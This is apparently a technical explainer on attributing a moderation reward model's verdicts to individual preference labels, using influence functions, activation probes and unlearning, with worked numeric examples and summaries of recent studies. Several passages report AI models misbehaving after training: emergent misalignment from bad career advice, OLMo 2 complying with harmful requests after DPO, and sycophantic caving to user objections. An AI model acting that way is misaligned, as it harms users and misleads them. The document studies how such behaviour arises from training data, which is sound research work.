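The disagreements need different fixes. More labels on veiled threats might help the reward model recognise them. The reward model already scores coded insults as moderators would, so more labels on those probably wouldn't help much. The platform could instead add some flagged examples of them to the supervised stage, so that the policy tries "flag" often enough to learn from the reward. For the figures of speech, moderators would have to label posts such as "I could murder a pizza", which they would presumably allow.

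## Estimating the effect of single labels with influence functions

A summary of the labels can show that moderators preferred to flag joking threats, but not which labels raised the score for "flag" on the leftovers joke. Retraining could show this, but only with thousands of runs per label. With an influence function, an engineer can estimate a label's effect from the model the platform already has. She calculates how the score would start to change if that label counted slightly less, then extends the trend to estimate the effect of removing it entirely. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to statistics in the 1970s and its use in machine learning to Koh and Liang in 2017.

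### From one label to a change in the score

The engineer first chooses an outcome to measure. To explain why the model flagged a post, she can use the difference in reward between flagging and allowing it, g = r("flag") − r("allow"). She can't use the verdict itself because influence functions need a gradient, and the verdict jumps between two values.

She then needs three quantities:

- The gradient of the outcome, ∇g, lists how much the gap would change with a small increase in each of the reward model's parameters.
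- The gradient of one label's loss, ∇ℓ, lists how much the training loss on that label would change. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so this gradient shows which way the label pulled.
- The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives of the total training loss. It shows how sharply the loss curves upwards when the parameters move away from their trained values.

At the lowest point of the total loss, L, the pulls of all the labels balance. If the weight of label k drops from 1 to 1 − t, they no longer balance, and the parameters θ move until they do:

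∇L(θ) − t ∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0

Differentiating this at t = 0 shows that the parameters start to move at a rate of H⁻¹∇ℓₖ. Multiplying by ∇g converts that movement into a change in the gap. Setting t to 1, as if the gap kept changing at the same rate until the label was gone, gives the estimate:

change in the gap from deleting label k ≈ ∇gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

Many papers calculate the effect of giving a label more weight instead, which reverses the sign.

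The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute. To see what it does, suppose a reward model has two parameters, one for violent words and one for family members, and adds up those that apply to a post. Moderators preferred "flag" on nine of the 12 labelled posts that had only a violent word, and on 60 of the 120 that had only a family member. The leftovers joke has both features.

Deleting a "flag" label on a violent post would lower the gap by 0.111, while deleting one on a family post would lower it by only 0.017. These figures come from dividing each label's gradient by the Hessian's entry for its parameter. The gradients are 0.25 for the violent label and 0.5 for the family label, so the family label would seem twice as influential if the engineer multiplied the gradients and ignored the Hessian. But only 12 labels determine the violence parameter, whose Hessian entry is 2.25, while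 120 determine the family parameter, whose entry is 30.

### The twelve labels again

The case of the twelve labels on joking threats, nine "flag" and three "allow", is simple enough that we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. The only parameter is the gap itself, so ∇g is 1. The best-fitting gap is ln 3, or 1.099, which gives "flag" a probability of 0.75.

The loss has a slope of −0.25 for a "flag" label and 0.75 for an "allow" label. Each label contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the Hessian, for a total of 2.25. Deleting one "flag" label should therefore change the gap by −0.25/2.25, or −0.111. The exact change is ln(8/3) − ln 3, or −0.118. For deleting one "allow" label, the estimated change is +0.333 and the exact change is +0.405.

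An "allow" label has three times the influence of a "flag" label because the size of a label's slope is the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. The model gives "flag" a probability of 3/4, so the slope has size 1/4 for a "flag" label and 3/4 for an "allow" label. The exact figures also show that rare choices have more effect per label here. The engineer wants to explain a flag, so she has to look for the labels whose deletion would lower the gap. If she ranked the labels by the size of their influence alone, team C's three "allow" labels would come top.

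Some researchers remove this difference. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, normalises the scores so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also scales the gradients to equal length. Doing this with the twelve labels would give every label a score of the same size, positive or negative. Such scores can still help find examples that push the model in the same direction, but they no longer estimate the effect of deleting a label.

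With 400 labels, 300 of them "flag", the estimate for deleting one "flag" label is −0.00333 and the exact change is −0.00334. The approximation is now very accurate because the effect is tiny. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped random labels in HH-RLHF and found that halving the average reward gap required swapping 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for another. In our one-parameter model it would take 23%. An explanation that names the single most influential label will therefore usually describe a very small effect.

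### Why single effects don't add up

To estimate the effect of deleting team A's four "flag" labels, the engineer would add up their scores and get −0.444. The exact change is −0.588. The sum underestimates the drop because each deletion lowers the probability the model gives to "flag", so each remaining "flag" label pushes the gap up more strongly. Each deletion also leaves fewer labels to keep the gap from moving. The fourth deletion lowers the gap by 0.182, but the sum counts it as 0.111.

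For all nine "flag" labels, the sum gives a change of −1, which would leave a gap of about 0.1. A platform that trusted this sum would conclude that the system would still flag the joke without those labels, and would wrongly tell the user that the flag didn't depend on them. In fact, only three "allow" labels would remain, and the probability of "flag" would fall to zero.

The scores for all twelve labels add up to zero, because the pulls balance at the lowest point of the loss. Their sum therefore doesn't show how much the feedback as a whole changed the verdict. To find that out, an engineer has to compare the finished system with the starting model.

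Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, show that influence functions often underestimate the effect of deletions even in logistic regression. They propose dividing each label's score by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature that the label itself supplies. Here h is 1/12. A more expensive alternative, called a Newton step, recalculates the curvature without the whole group. These are the changes in the gap for the twelve labels:

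| Labels deleted | Exact | Influence function | Rescaled | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "flag" | −0.118 | −0.111 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| One "allow" | +0.405 | +0.333 | +0.364 | +0.364 |
| Team A's four "flag" | −0.588 | −0.444 | −0.485 | −0.667 |
| Team B's five "flag" | −0.811 | −0.556 | −0.606 | −0.952 |
| All nine "flag" | Falls without limit | −1.000 | −1.091 | −4.000 |

Rescaling helps a little, but it still predicts a gap of 0.008 after all nine deletions, which would also leave the flag in place. Only the Newton step correctly predicts that the flag would be lifted, though it overestimates the effect for each team.

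The rescaled estimates did much better in Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments, where they closely matched refitted models on five datasets of images, text and sound. Those experiments removed at most 5% of the data, whereas deleting team A's labels removes a third of the total. They also used logistic regression on fixed features. A platform could create a similar setup by freezing the language model and training only the reward model's final layer on the labels, although the reward model might then learn less from them.

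A total can also hide disagreement within a group. If a team had given three "flag" labels and one "allow" label, its scores would add up to zero. That total is correct, since deleting all four labels would leave the probability at 0.75, but it would be misleading to say that none of them mattered. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sorting a group's members into clusters with similar effects. With the same approach, the platform could report that some of a team's labels made the flag more likely and others made it less likely.

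### What the estimate means in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Both assumptions hold for the twelve labels. The loss of a large neural network has many low points, and in some directions it is flat or curves downwards, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Engineers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no downward curvature. They also add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. The calculation then works, but its result is not guaranteed to match that of retraining.

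*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. In 2020, Basu and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining and called them fragile and often erroneous. They found that the estimates' accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth and on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

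To find the cause, Bae and colleagues trained networks for several tasks, then retrained each one without each of 20 training examples in turn. For five image classifiers, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 20 deletions per network, but they offer little support for using the estimates to predict the effects of retraining.

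Most of the mismatch came from differences in what the two procedures do:

- Retraining starts again from the original initial parameters, while the influence function starts from the finished model. If the loss has several low points, the two can end up in different ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their old values. Retraining has no such restriction.
- Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Some of the difference after retraining can then come from further training rather than from the missing example.

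The rest of the error came from extrapolating in a straight line and approximating the inverse Hessian. These errors were much smaller when the researchers deleted one example. The straight-line error rose sharply when they deleted a larger share of the data, the same problem that affected the estimates for whole teams.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They called the quantity that the estimates do approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished model and finds new parameters that minimise:

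change in predictions on the training data + (λ/2) × (change in parameters)² − (1/N) × loss on the deleted example

N is the number of training examples. The minus sign favours fitting the deleted example less well, while the other terms penalise any other change. With the twelve labels and no damping, this gives exactly the same result as deleting the label. In the five image classifiers, the estimates correlated with the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99. Agreement on rankings varied more, falling to 0.52 for one network.

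This reading is now common in work on language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) says the usual calculation gives the exact influence on a different object. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* therefore interprets its scores as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

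Choi and colleagues also used the PBRF as their standard. They gave each cluster of examples its own weight, using the curvature that a simple sum leaves out. On small image classifiers, this predicted the effect of deleting groups better than the sum did. They did not compare the predictions with retraining, so the improvement doesn't show that the method could predict what would happen if a platform retrained without a team's labels.

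Bae and colleagues argue that people rarely need to predict retraining exactly, because they mostly want to find influential or mislabelled examples. This is a good defence for an engineer deciding which labels to review, but it is less convincing when a user appeals a decision. The PBRF has one advantage in an appeal, because it concerns the particular model that flagged the post. But a user who asks whether the moderators taught the system to flag jokes is asking what would have happened if the moderators had made other choices. The platform could use influence scores alone to justify saying "The score for flagging your post is sensitive to these labels", but it would need retraining to justify saying "Without these labels, we would have allowed your post".

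### Finding biased labels in a real preference dataset

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned about 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have had about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They made the calculation manageable in two steps.

For the inverse Hessian, they used an earlier method called DataInf. It treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each label, built from that label's gradient. DataInf inverts each matrix separately with a short formula and then averages the inverses, whereas the correct order is to average first and then invert. With this approximation, the engineer needs only dot products between gradients.

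On the twelve labels with almost no damping, this shortcut makes every estimate 2.3 times too large, so the effect of deleting a "flag" label becomes −0.259 instead of −0.111. The ranking stays the same because there is only one parameter. With millions of parameters, the error can differ between directions and could change the ranking. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. They couldn't measure the actual error because nobody can compute the exact values for a model of this size.

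They then compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They shuffled the numbers in it, multiplied each by +1 or −1 at random, divided them into 65,536 bins and kept only the sum of each bin. The random signs make products of unrelated numbers cancel on average, so the dot products stay roughly the same. For 100,000 comparisons, the whole calculation took about 11 hours instead of 29. The scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with those from uncompressed gradients.

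To test whether the scores could reveal bias, they flipped some of the labels in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one version of the data, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer. The outcome was the reward model's loss on a separate validation set, in which people had preferred the shorter or the less sycophantic answer. They suspected the labels that increased this loss the most.

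The scores separated flipped from unflipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of four simpler scoring methods reached 0.616 and 0.585. Even an AUC of 0.80 means many false alarms when bad labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the method also flagged about a third of the unflipped ones. Of the roughly 5,500 labels flagged, about 790, or one in seven, were flipped. A platform could use such a list to decide which labels to review first, but it shouldn't delete everything on it.

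The top of the list was more reliable. Min and colleagues also scored the original labels, with none flipped, and asked four people, two of whom had co-written the study, to compare the answers again without seeing those labels. For the length test, the judges disagreed with 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. A disagreement doesn't prove that the original label was wrong, and the 33 random sycophancy labels had not been picked out as suspicious.

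The results also depended heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced the comparisons won by short answers with ones won by long answers, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the scores now tended to treat the planted labels as helpful. When they took comparisons won by short answers from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620. An influence score therefore measures harm relative to a standard that somebody has chosen. If an auditor at the platform used posts judged by team C as the validation set, team A's "flag" labels would look harmful, and the reverse would happen if team A had judged the posts.

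Min and colleagues then flipped the most suspicious labels in the dataset with planted length bias and retrained the reward model. Flipping 9.84% of all labels raised the model's accuracy on comparisons won by the shorter answer from 49.9% to 64.1%, but they had used these same comparisons to choose which labels to flip. On comparisons won by the longer answer, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighted by size, the two sets give an overall accuracy of about 47% before and 49% after, no better than guessing. Flipping the labels changed the reward model's preference for long answers, but these figures don't show that it became better at predicting what people prefer.

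### Teaching one labeler from another's choices

In another experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to correct a labeller's strategy. They simulated an expert called Alice, who labelled 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert called Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both saw the same human ratings of each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weighted these ratings differently. Alice gave correctness the most weight and counted verbosity against an answer. In one version, Bob gave complexity and verbosity almost three times as much weight as correctness.

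The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each label by how it affected the model's loss on Alice's labels. They split Bob's labels into a more helpful half and a more harmful half, then used a simple classifier to find the weights that best separated the halves. These became Bob's new weights.

Across five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%, while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for the method to work reasonably well. A platform could try something similar by having a senior moderator label 50 posts and showing other moderators which of their choices conflict most with hers.

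Real moderators would be harder to correct than Bob. Two of them may disagree about whether a post is a joke and how much that matters. They also couldn't adopt new numerical weights. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest experiments with people.

### From a validation set to one flag

Min and colleagues explained the loss on a whole validation set. The formula also works for one post if the engineer replaces the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the reward gap on the leftovers joke. If the platform used DPO, she could use the policy's preference for "flag" as the outcome. With a separate reward model, the influence scores explain only the reward gap, and she would still have to find out how that gap affected the policy during reinforcement learning.

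The evidence for validation sets may not apply to a single post. In Min and colleagues' bias tests, detection improved as they enlarged the validation set to about 50 comparisons and then levelled off, so scores for one post are probably noisier. The engineer could write a few dozen versions of the joke, such as "I'll strangle my sister if she touches my fries", and check whether the same labels rank highest for most of them.

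*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025), a smaller study of preference labels, had less encouraging results. It trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs scored as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

The study also tested gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian. It was no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs but did better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% left accuracy at about 56%. The two rankings largely overlapped on the most harmful pairs but hardly at all on the most helpful.

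This matters for an appeal, because an engineer looking for the labels that supported a flag needs the helpful ones, where "helpful" means that a label pushed the model towards the flag. If the two methods produce very different lists, she has little reason to trust either without retraining the model.

### Testing the scores by retraining

The most thorough recent test by retraining used bad advice instead of preference labels. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. Models trained on such narrow material often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned OLMo 3 did so about 45% of the time on a set of test questions.

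The researchers scored every example by its influence on these harmful answers, removed a fifth of the data and retrained with 12 different seeds:

| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| 20% at random | Almost unchanged |
| 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |

The scores helped predict the effects of retraining, even though the model was a large neural network. They were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data, the models trained on higher-scoring tenths generally gave more harmful answers. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as approximating the Hessian, which took much more compute.

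This only partly answers the charge of fragility. Paulo and colleagues measured the average effect of more than a thousand examples on answers to 44 questions, which is very different from measuring the effect of one label on one flag. Removing the most influential fifth also left most of the harmful behaviour in place. An overdetermined flag could likewise remain after its most influential labels were removed.

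The scores also worked best for the model that produced them. Scores from one family of models still helped filter the data for another, but less well. If the platform has replaced its reward model since it flagged the joke, the engineer should calculate the scores with the saved copy of the old one.

Even an accurate score doesn't explain why a label was influential. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a training example may score highly because it shares a different feature with the output, one that often appears alongside the feature of interest. To test this, they trained pairs of language models, one on a full set of texts and the other on the same texts without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They used cases where only the model trained on the full set had learned the pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They then checked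 whether three versions of the influence function identified those sentences.

The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The share that did varied with what the model was learning, the model's size and the method. The models were small and learned from ordinary text, so the results may not hold for reward models.

The platform could run the same kind of test by training one reward model with the labels on joking threats and one without them, then checking whether only the first scores flagging such jokes higher than leaving them alone. If the labels with the highest influence on the leftovers joke were about short posts or posts about brothers, the engineer would know not to describe them to the user as decisions about jokes.

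## Finding responsible comparisons in the model's internal representations

An influence function compares gradients, which can have millions of entries for each label. Comparing the model's activations instead takes far fewer numbers. An engineer turns the output she wants to explain into a vector of perhaps a few thousand activations, does the same for each preference pair, and looks for pairs whose vectors point in a similar direction to the output's.

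A match only gives her a lead. She still has to show that the model would have behaved differently without the labels she found.

### Building an output out of labels

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* presents a method called XRLHF, which uses the features that the reward model computes just before its final layer. That layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. For every preference pair, XRLHF subtracts the features of the rejected output from those of the chosen one. It then searches for a few pairs whose differences have a weighted average that matches the features of the output being explained.

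Two features are enough to show how this works. Suppose one tracks violent wording and the other tracks people close to the writer. On the leftovers joke, the features for "flag" minus those for "allow" are (4, 2). The reward model multiplies the features by 0.5 and 0.1, so the reward gap is 2.2. These are the three nearest labels, and in each the moderator preferred "flag":

| Post | Feature difference | Distance from the joke | Reward gap |
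|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll strangle my flatmate if she takes my charger again" | (6, 2) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| "I'll slap my sister if she borrows my coat again" | (2, 4) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| "Somebody should slap that referee" | (2, −1) | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The algorithm adds labels in order of distance until the joke lies inside their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around their points. The charger post is a single point some way from the joke. Adding the coat post gives a line segment, which passes through (4, 3) but misses the joke at (4, 2). Adding the referee post gives a triangle that contains the joke, so the algorithm stops and solves for the weights, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same weights give the score, 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 2.2.

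If an output lies outside the hull of all the labels, the algorithm explains the nearest point of the hull instead. Suppose these were the only labels and a more violent joke lay at (8, 2). The nearest point would be the charger post, which would get a weight of 1. The post's gap is 3.2 but the new joke's is 4.2, so part of the joke's score would remain unexplained.

Responses probably fall outside the hull often. Explaining a response inside it usually takes one more label than there are features, and real reward models have thousands of features. In an experiment with opt-1.3B, a small language model with about 2,000 features, the method found only 1,073 pairs to explain about 147 responses, so most of those responses were probably outside the hull.

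The weights only describe where the labels lie, so they aren't shares of responsibility, even though they look like them. If the points stay in the same places, the charger post gets 0.5 whether moderators labelled it once or 300 times, though 300 labels would have shaped the reward model far more. The algorithm is also unlikely to reach "allow" labels on joking threats, because they point the opposite way and are therefore far from the joke. A user who saw the result wouldn't learn that team C had disagreed.

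The argument for the method also fails when labels conflict. The argument is that training gives the chosen outputs in the training pairs high rewards relative to the rejected ones, so an output that resembles those pairs should score highly too. But if the same kind of post has nine "flag" labels and three "allow" labels, training leaves the reward for "allow" 1.1 points below the reward for "flag", even though three moderators chose "allow".

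Another weakness is that XRLHF uses the features of a single response without subtracting those of an alternative. Adding a constant to one feature of every response would leave the reward gaps unchanged but move the single response relative to the pairs, so the method could choose different labels. A platform with only two verdicts can avoid this by subtracting the features of the other verdict, as in the example.

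### Unlearning the labels

XRLHF then reduces the effect of the labels it finds. It first takes gradient steps that make the reward model less likely to reproduce those labels. Next, it fine-tunes the policy to score well under the altered reward model on the prompts that had led to unsatisfactory responses. A KL penalty discourages changes on the other prompts.

The researchers tested this on dialogue and summarisation. They had the trained policy respond to 500 held-out prompts for each task and scored the responses with an open-source reward model. They set the threshold for "unsatisfactory" after people judged a sample of 50 responses. Between 24% and 29% of responses fell below it, and the pairs the method found for these responses made up just over 2% of the reward model's training data.

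After unlearning, the policies' win rates against the supervised models rose in all 16 comparisons, by between 4.1 and 13.3 percentage points. The comparisons covered three models, two algorithms and two judges, the reward model and GPT-4. With opt-1.3B and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward model preferred the policy's responses to the supervised model's on 68.3% of test prompts before unlearning and 76.4% after. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 68.0% and 78.5%.

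The study says a similar improvement validates its explanations' "high fidelity". On the prompts with unsatisfactory responses, the new policies beat the old ones between 68.6% and 81.3% of the time. But the new policies had also received extra training on these same prompts, which might have improved their responses regardless of which pairs the reward model had unlearned. The study doesn't report the obvious control, in its main text or appendices, which is to unlearn the same number of random pairs and repeat the fine-tuning.

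An appendix shows how much the result depends on the fine-tuning. When the researchers dropped the KL penalty, opt-1.3B's win rate on the unsatisfactory prompts rose from 76.5% to 88.2%. The explanations had not changed, so their accuracy can't account for the rise. On all 500 prompts, the win rate fell from 73.4% to 43.7%.

The way the researchers chose the prompts could also exaggerate the improvement. An unusually bad score is often partly due to chance, so a new response to the same prompt would tend to score better even if the policy hadn't changed.

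The study's worked example shows that a correct label can contribute to a bad response. A user wanted to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested leggings. One of the pairs that XRLHF found came from a conversation in which someone had asked about casual clothes and the chosen answer suggested leggings, which was reasonable advice for that request. Similarly, a moderator's decision to flag a real threat could have contributed to the flag on the leftovers joke, and the platform would have no reason to correct that decision.

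### Explaining a change instead of an output

XRLHF finds labels for any output, including one that the starting model would have given anyway. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the responses before and after training. They feed both responses to the starting model and average its activations at one layer over the words of each response. They do the same with the two responses in each preference pair, then subtract:

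behaviour vector = activations for the new response − activations for the old response

pair vector = activations for the chosen response − activations for the rejected response

Each pair's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the behaviour vector. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score suggests that the label pushed the model in the direction it moved. At platform B, the model usually flags the joke both before and after training, so comparing its usual verdicts gives a behaviour vector of zero and there is nothing to trace to the labels.

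This approach relies on evidence that many behaviours correspond roughly to directions in a model's activations. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) connects it to influence functions. The paper estimates how training examples influence a direction instead of one output, and shows that simple comparisons with a direction approximate these estimates. In its tests, which included real post-training datasets, the simple comparisons performed about as well and were more than ten times faster.

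Kowal and colleagues also warn that using a single output can favour training examples with similar wording over ones with similar meaning. For the leftovers joke, the engineer might get a list of posts about brothers and food.

Our platform would have to adjust the method because its pairs always contain the same two verdicts, so the vectors might mostly reflect the difference between the words "flag" and "allow". Suppose the behaviour vector for the joke is (10, 2, 1), where the 10 comes from the words. A "flag" label on the charger post, with the vector (10, 2, 0), scores 0.995. A "flag" label on a spam post, with the vector (10, −2, 0), still scores 0.92. If the engineer subtracts the shared (10, 0, 0) from all three vectors, the scores become 0.89 and −0.89. She can estimate the shared part by averaging the "flag" minus "allow" vectors over many posts.

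Xiao and Aranguri also used the vectors to look for unreported changes. They took random samples of user prompts and preference pairs, compared every prompt's behaviour vector with every pair vector, and grouped prompts that matched similar pairs. They then read the groups to see what had changed. One group showed that DPO had taught OLMo 2 to give longer replies to greetings. A separate check confirmed this, with the average reply growing from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to 34. A moderation platform could use the same approach to discover, before anyone appealed, that its system had started flagging remarks about murdering a pizza.

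### Removing and switching labels in OLMo 2

Another group of prompts combined harmful requests with a harmless formatting instruction. After DPO, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with these requests, though it would normally refuse them without the instruction. On 120 test prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its responses were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO.

To find the pairs behind this, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors for 150 other prompts and ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely they matched the average. They first checked the averaged vector by adding it to the starting model's activations, which raised the share of harmful responses from near zero to 29%. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched which response counted as chosen, and trained the model again.

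They compared this ranking with two others. One came from LESS, a gradient method that leaves out the Hessian. For the other, a language model rated how toxic the chosen and rejected responses were. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining:

| How they selected the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
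|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the behaviour, about 8% of the data, left 2.86% of responses harmful, compared with 6.67% after removing 30,000 random pairs. This comparison with random removal, which the XRLHF study lacks, is good evidence that the selected pairs taught the model much of this behaviour. The method's advantage over the two alternatives is less clear, because both did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs.

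Switching labels lowered the rate the most, to 1.66%, but switching 30,000 random labels achieved nearly half of that reduction, lowering the rate to 4.96%. Compared with this random control, choosing the labels by their activations cut the rate by two-thirds, rather than the 78% that Xiao and Aranguri report relative to the original model. Switching so many labels also reduced accuracy on maths problems from 72.5% to between 68% and 70%, however the labels were chosen.

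The three random removals gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, so small differences in the table may be noise. The study's margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

Ranking all the pairs by activations took 12 hours on one H100 AI chip and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the toxicity ratings cost $500. These figures don't include the retraining or the search for the 150 prompts. For that search, two models each answered 8,000 prompts 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without it, for a total of 3.2 million responses. A platform that wants to explain one flag could skip the search, but a vector from a single post would probably be noisier.

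When Xiao and Aranguri read the top-ranked pairs, they found harmful requests for which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them. Software marked the best-graded response as chosen and picked a rejected one at random from the rest. No person made these choices, so it would be wrong to claim that human feedback taught OLMo 2 this behaviour. The experiment shows that the method can find influential pairs, but human labels may contain more disagreement and be harder to trace.

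Xiao and Aranguri also traced the behaviour to the models that wrote the responses. They looked for models whose chosen responses appeared unusually often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair involving the four most over-represented models. This lowered the rate of harmful responses to 2.33%, or to 1.17% when they ranked each pair by its best match with any of the 150 separate vectors.

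The 1.17% rate is lower than any in the table, but it came from removing much more data. The four models had written the chosen response in more than 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the study didn't remove a random set of the same size for comparison. A platform could trace a behaviour to teams of moderators in the same way, but it would need to make that comparison before blaming a team.

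The method also needs the training data and a saved copy of the starting model, which few developers release. Xiao and Aranguri retrained only OLMo 2, and only for one behaviour. They say nobody has tested whether the method works for RLHF with a separate reward model.

### When every pair contributes a little

The behaviour in OLMo 2 came largely from a recognisable kind of bad label, but other behaviours have no such source. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that no small subset of examples was critical for a network to learn a concept. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in preference data.

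They studied OLMo 3, the next version of the model. After it correctly answered each of 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, they objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12.5% before DPO to 31.6% after.

Nothing obvious in the pairs explained the rise. Of about 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrected the model on a fact, and none of the responses showed this kind of sycophancy. They also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the user's opinion. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time. The model trained on these labels gave in more often, even though an auditor who summarised them would reasonably conclude that they discouraged agreement with false claims.

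The explanation lies in who wrote the responses. For nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to 13.6% of objections in the same test, and the small one to 0.6%. When two models divide the work like this, the reward that best fits the labels for a response y is:

reward(y) = ln[ P(large model writes y) / P(small model writes y) ]

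This reward favours anything the large model does more often than the small one, including things that neither model does in the training pairs. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximate the reward by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates, which is about 3.1.

To test this, they had other pairs of models write new responses to the same prompts and trained OLMo 3 on each dataset. Across these datasets, the log ratio explained about 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. When Qwen3-32B's responses were the chosen ones, the rate was between 35% and 38% (the study gives both figures). Swapping which model's responses were chosen and which were rejected lowered it to 0.6%.

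Reversing the roles also lowered the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, from 56.3% before DPO to 39.3%, partly because its answers were often too long for the space allowed. Some of the fall in sycophancy may therefore be a side effect of training the model to imitate a weaker one. The pattern across the other datasets and a second experiment with Tülu 3 are more convincing. DPO on Tülu 3's original data had slightly reduced how often it gave in, but DPO on the two Qwen models' responses to the same prompts raised the rate from 11.4% to 27.0%.

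Blank and colleagues then tried to find the pairs responsible for the sycophancy. They ranked the pairs by Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000, but this barely reduced sycophancy. They also used a different method to select the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to increase it. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, those pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones, although that method did work on another preference dataset.

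They also trained the model on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models:

| Pairs in the sample | Gave in to objections |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

A random 75,000 pairs had almost the same effect as the whole dataset, so more than 70% of the data could be removed without reducing sycophancy. Blank and colleagues conclude that the cause is spread across the whole dataset.

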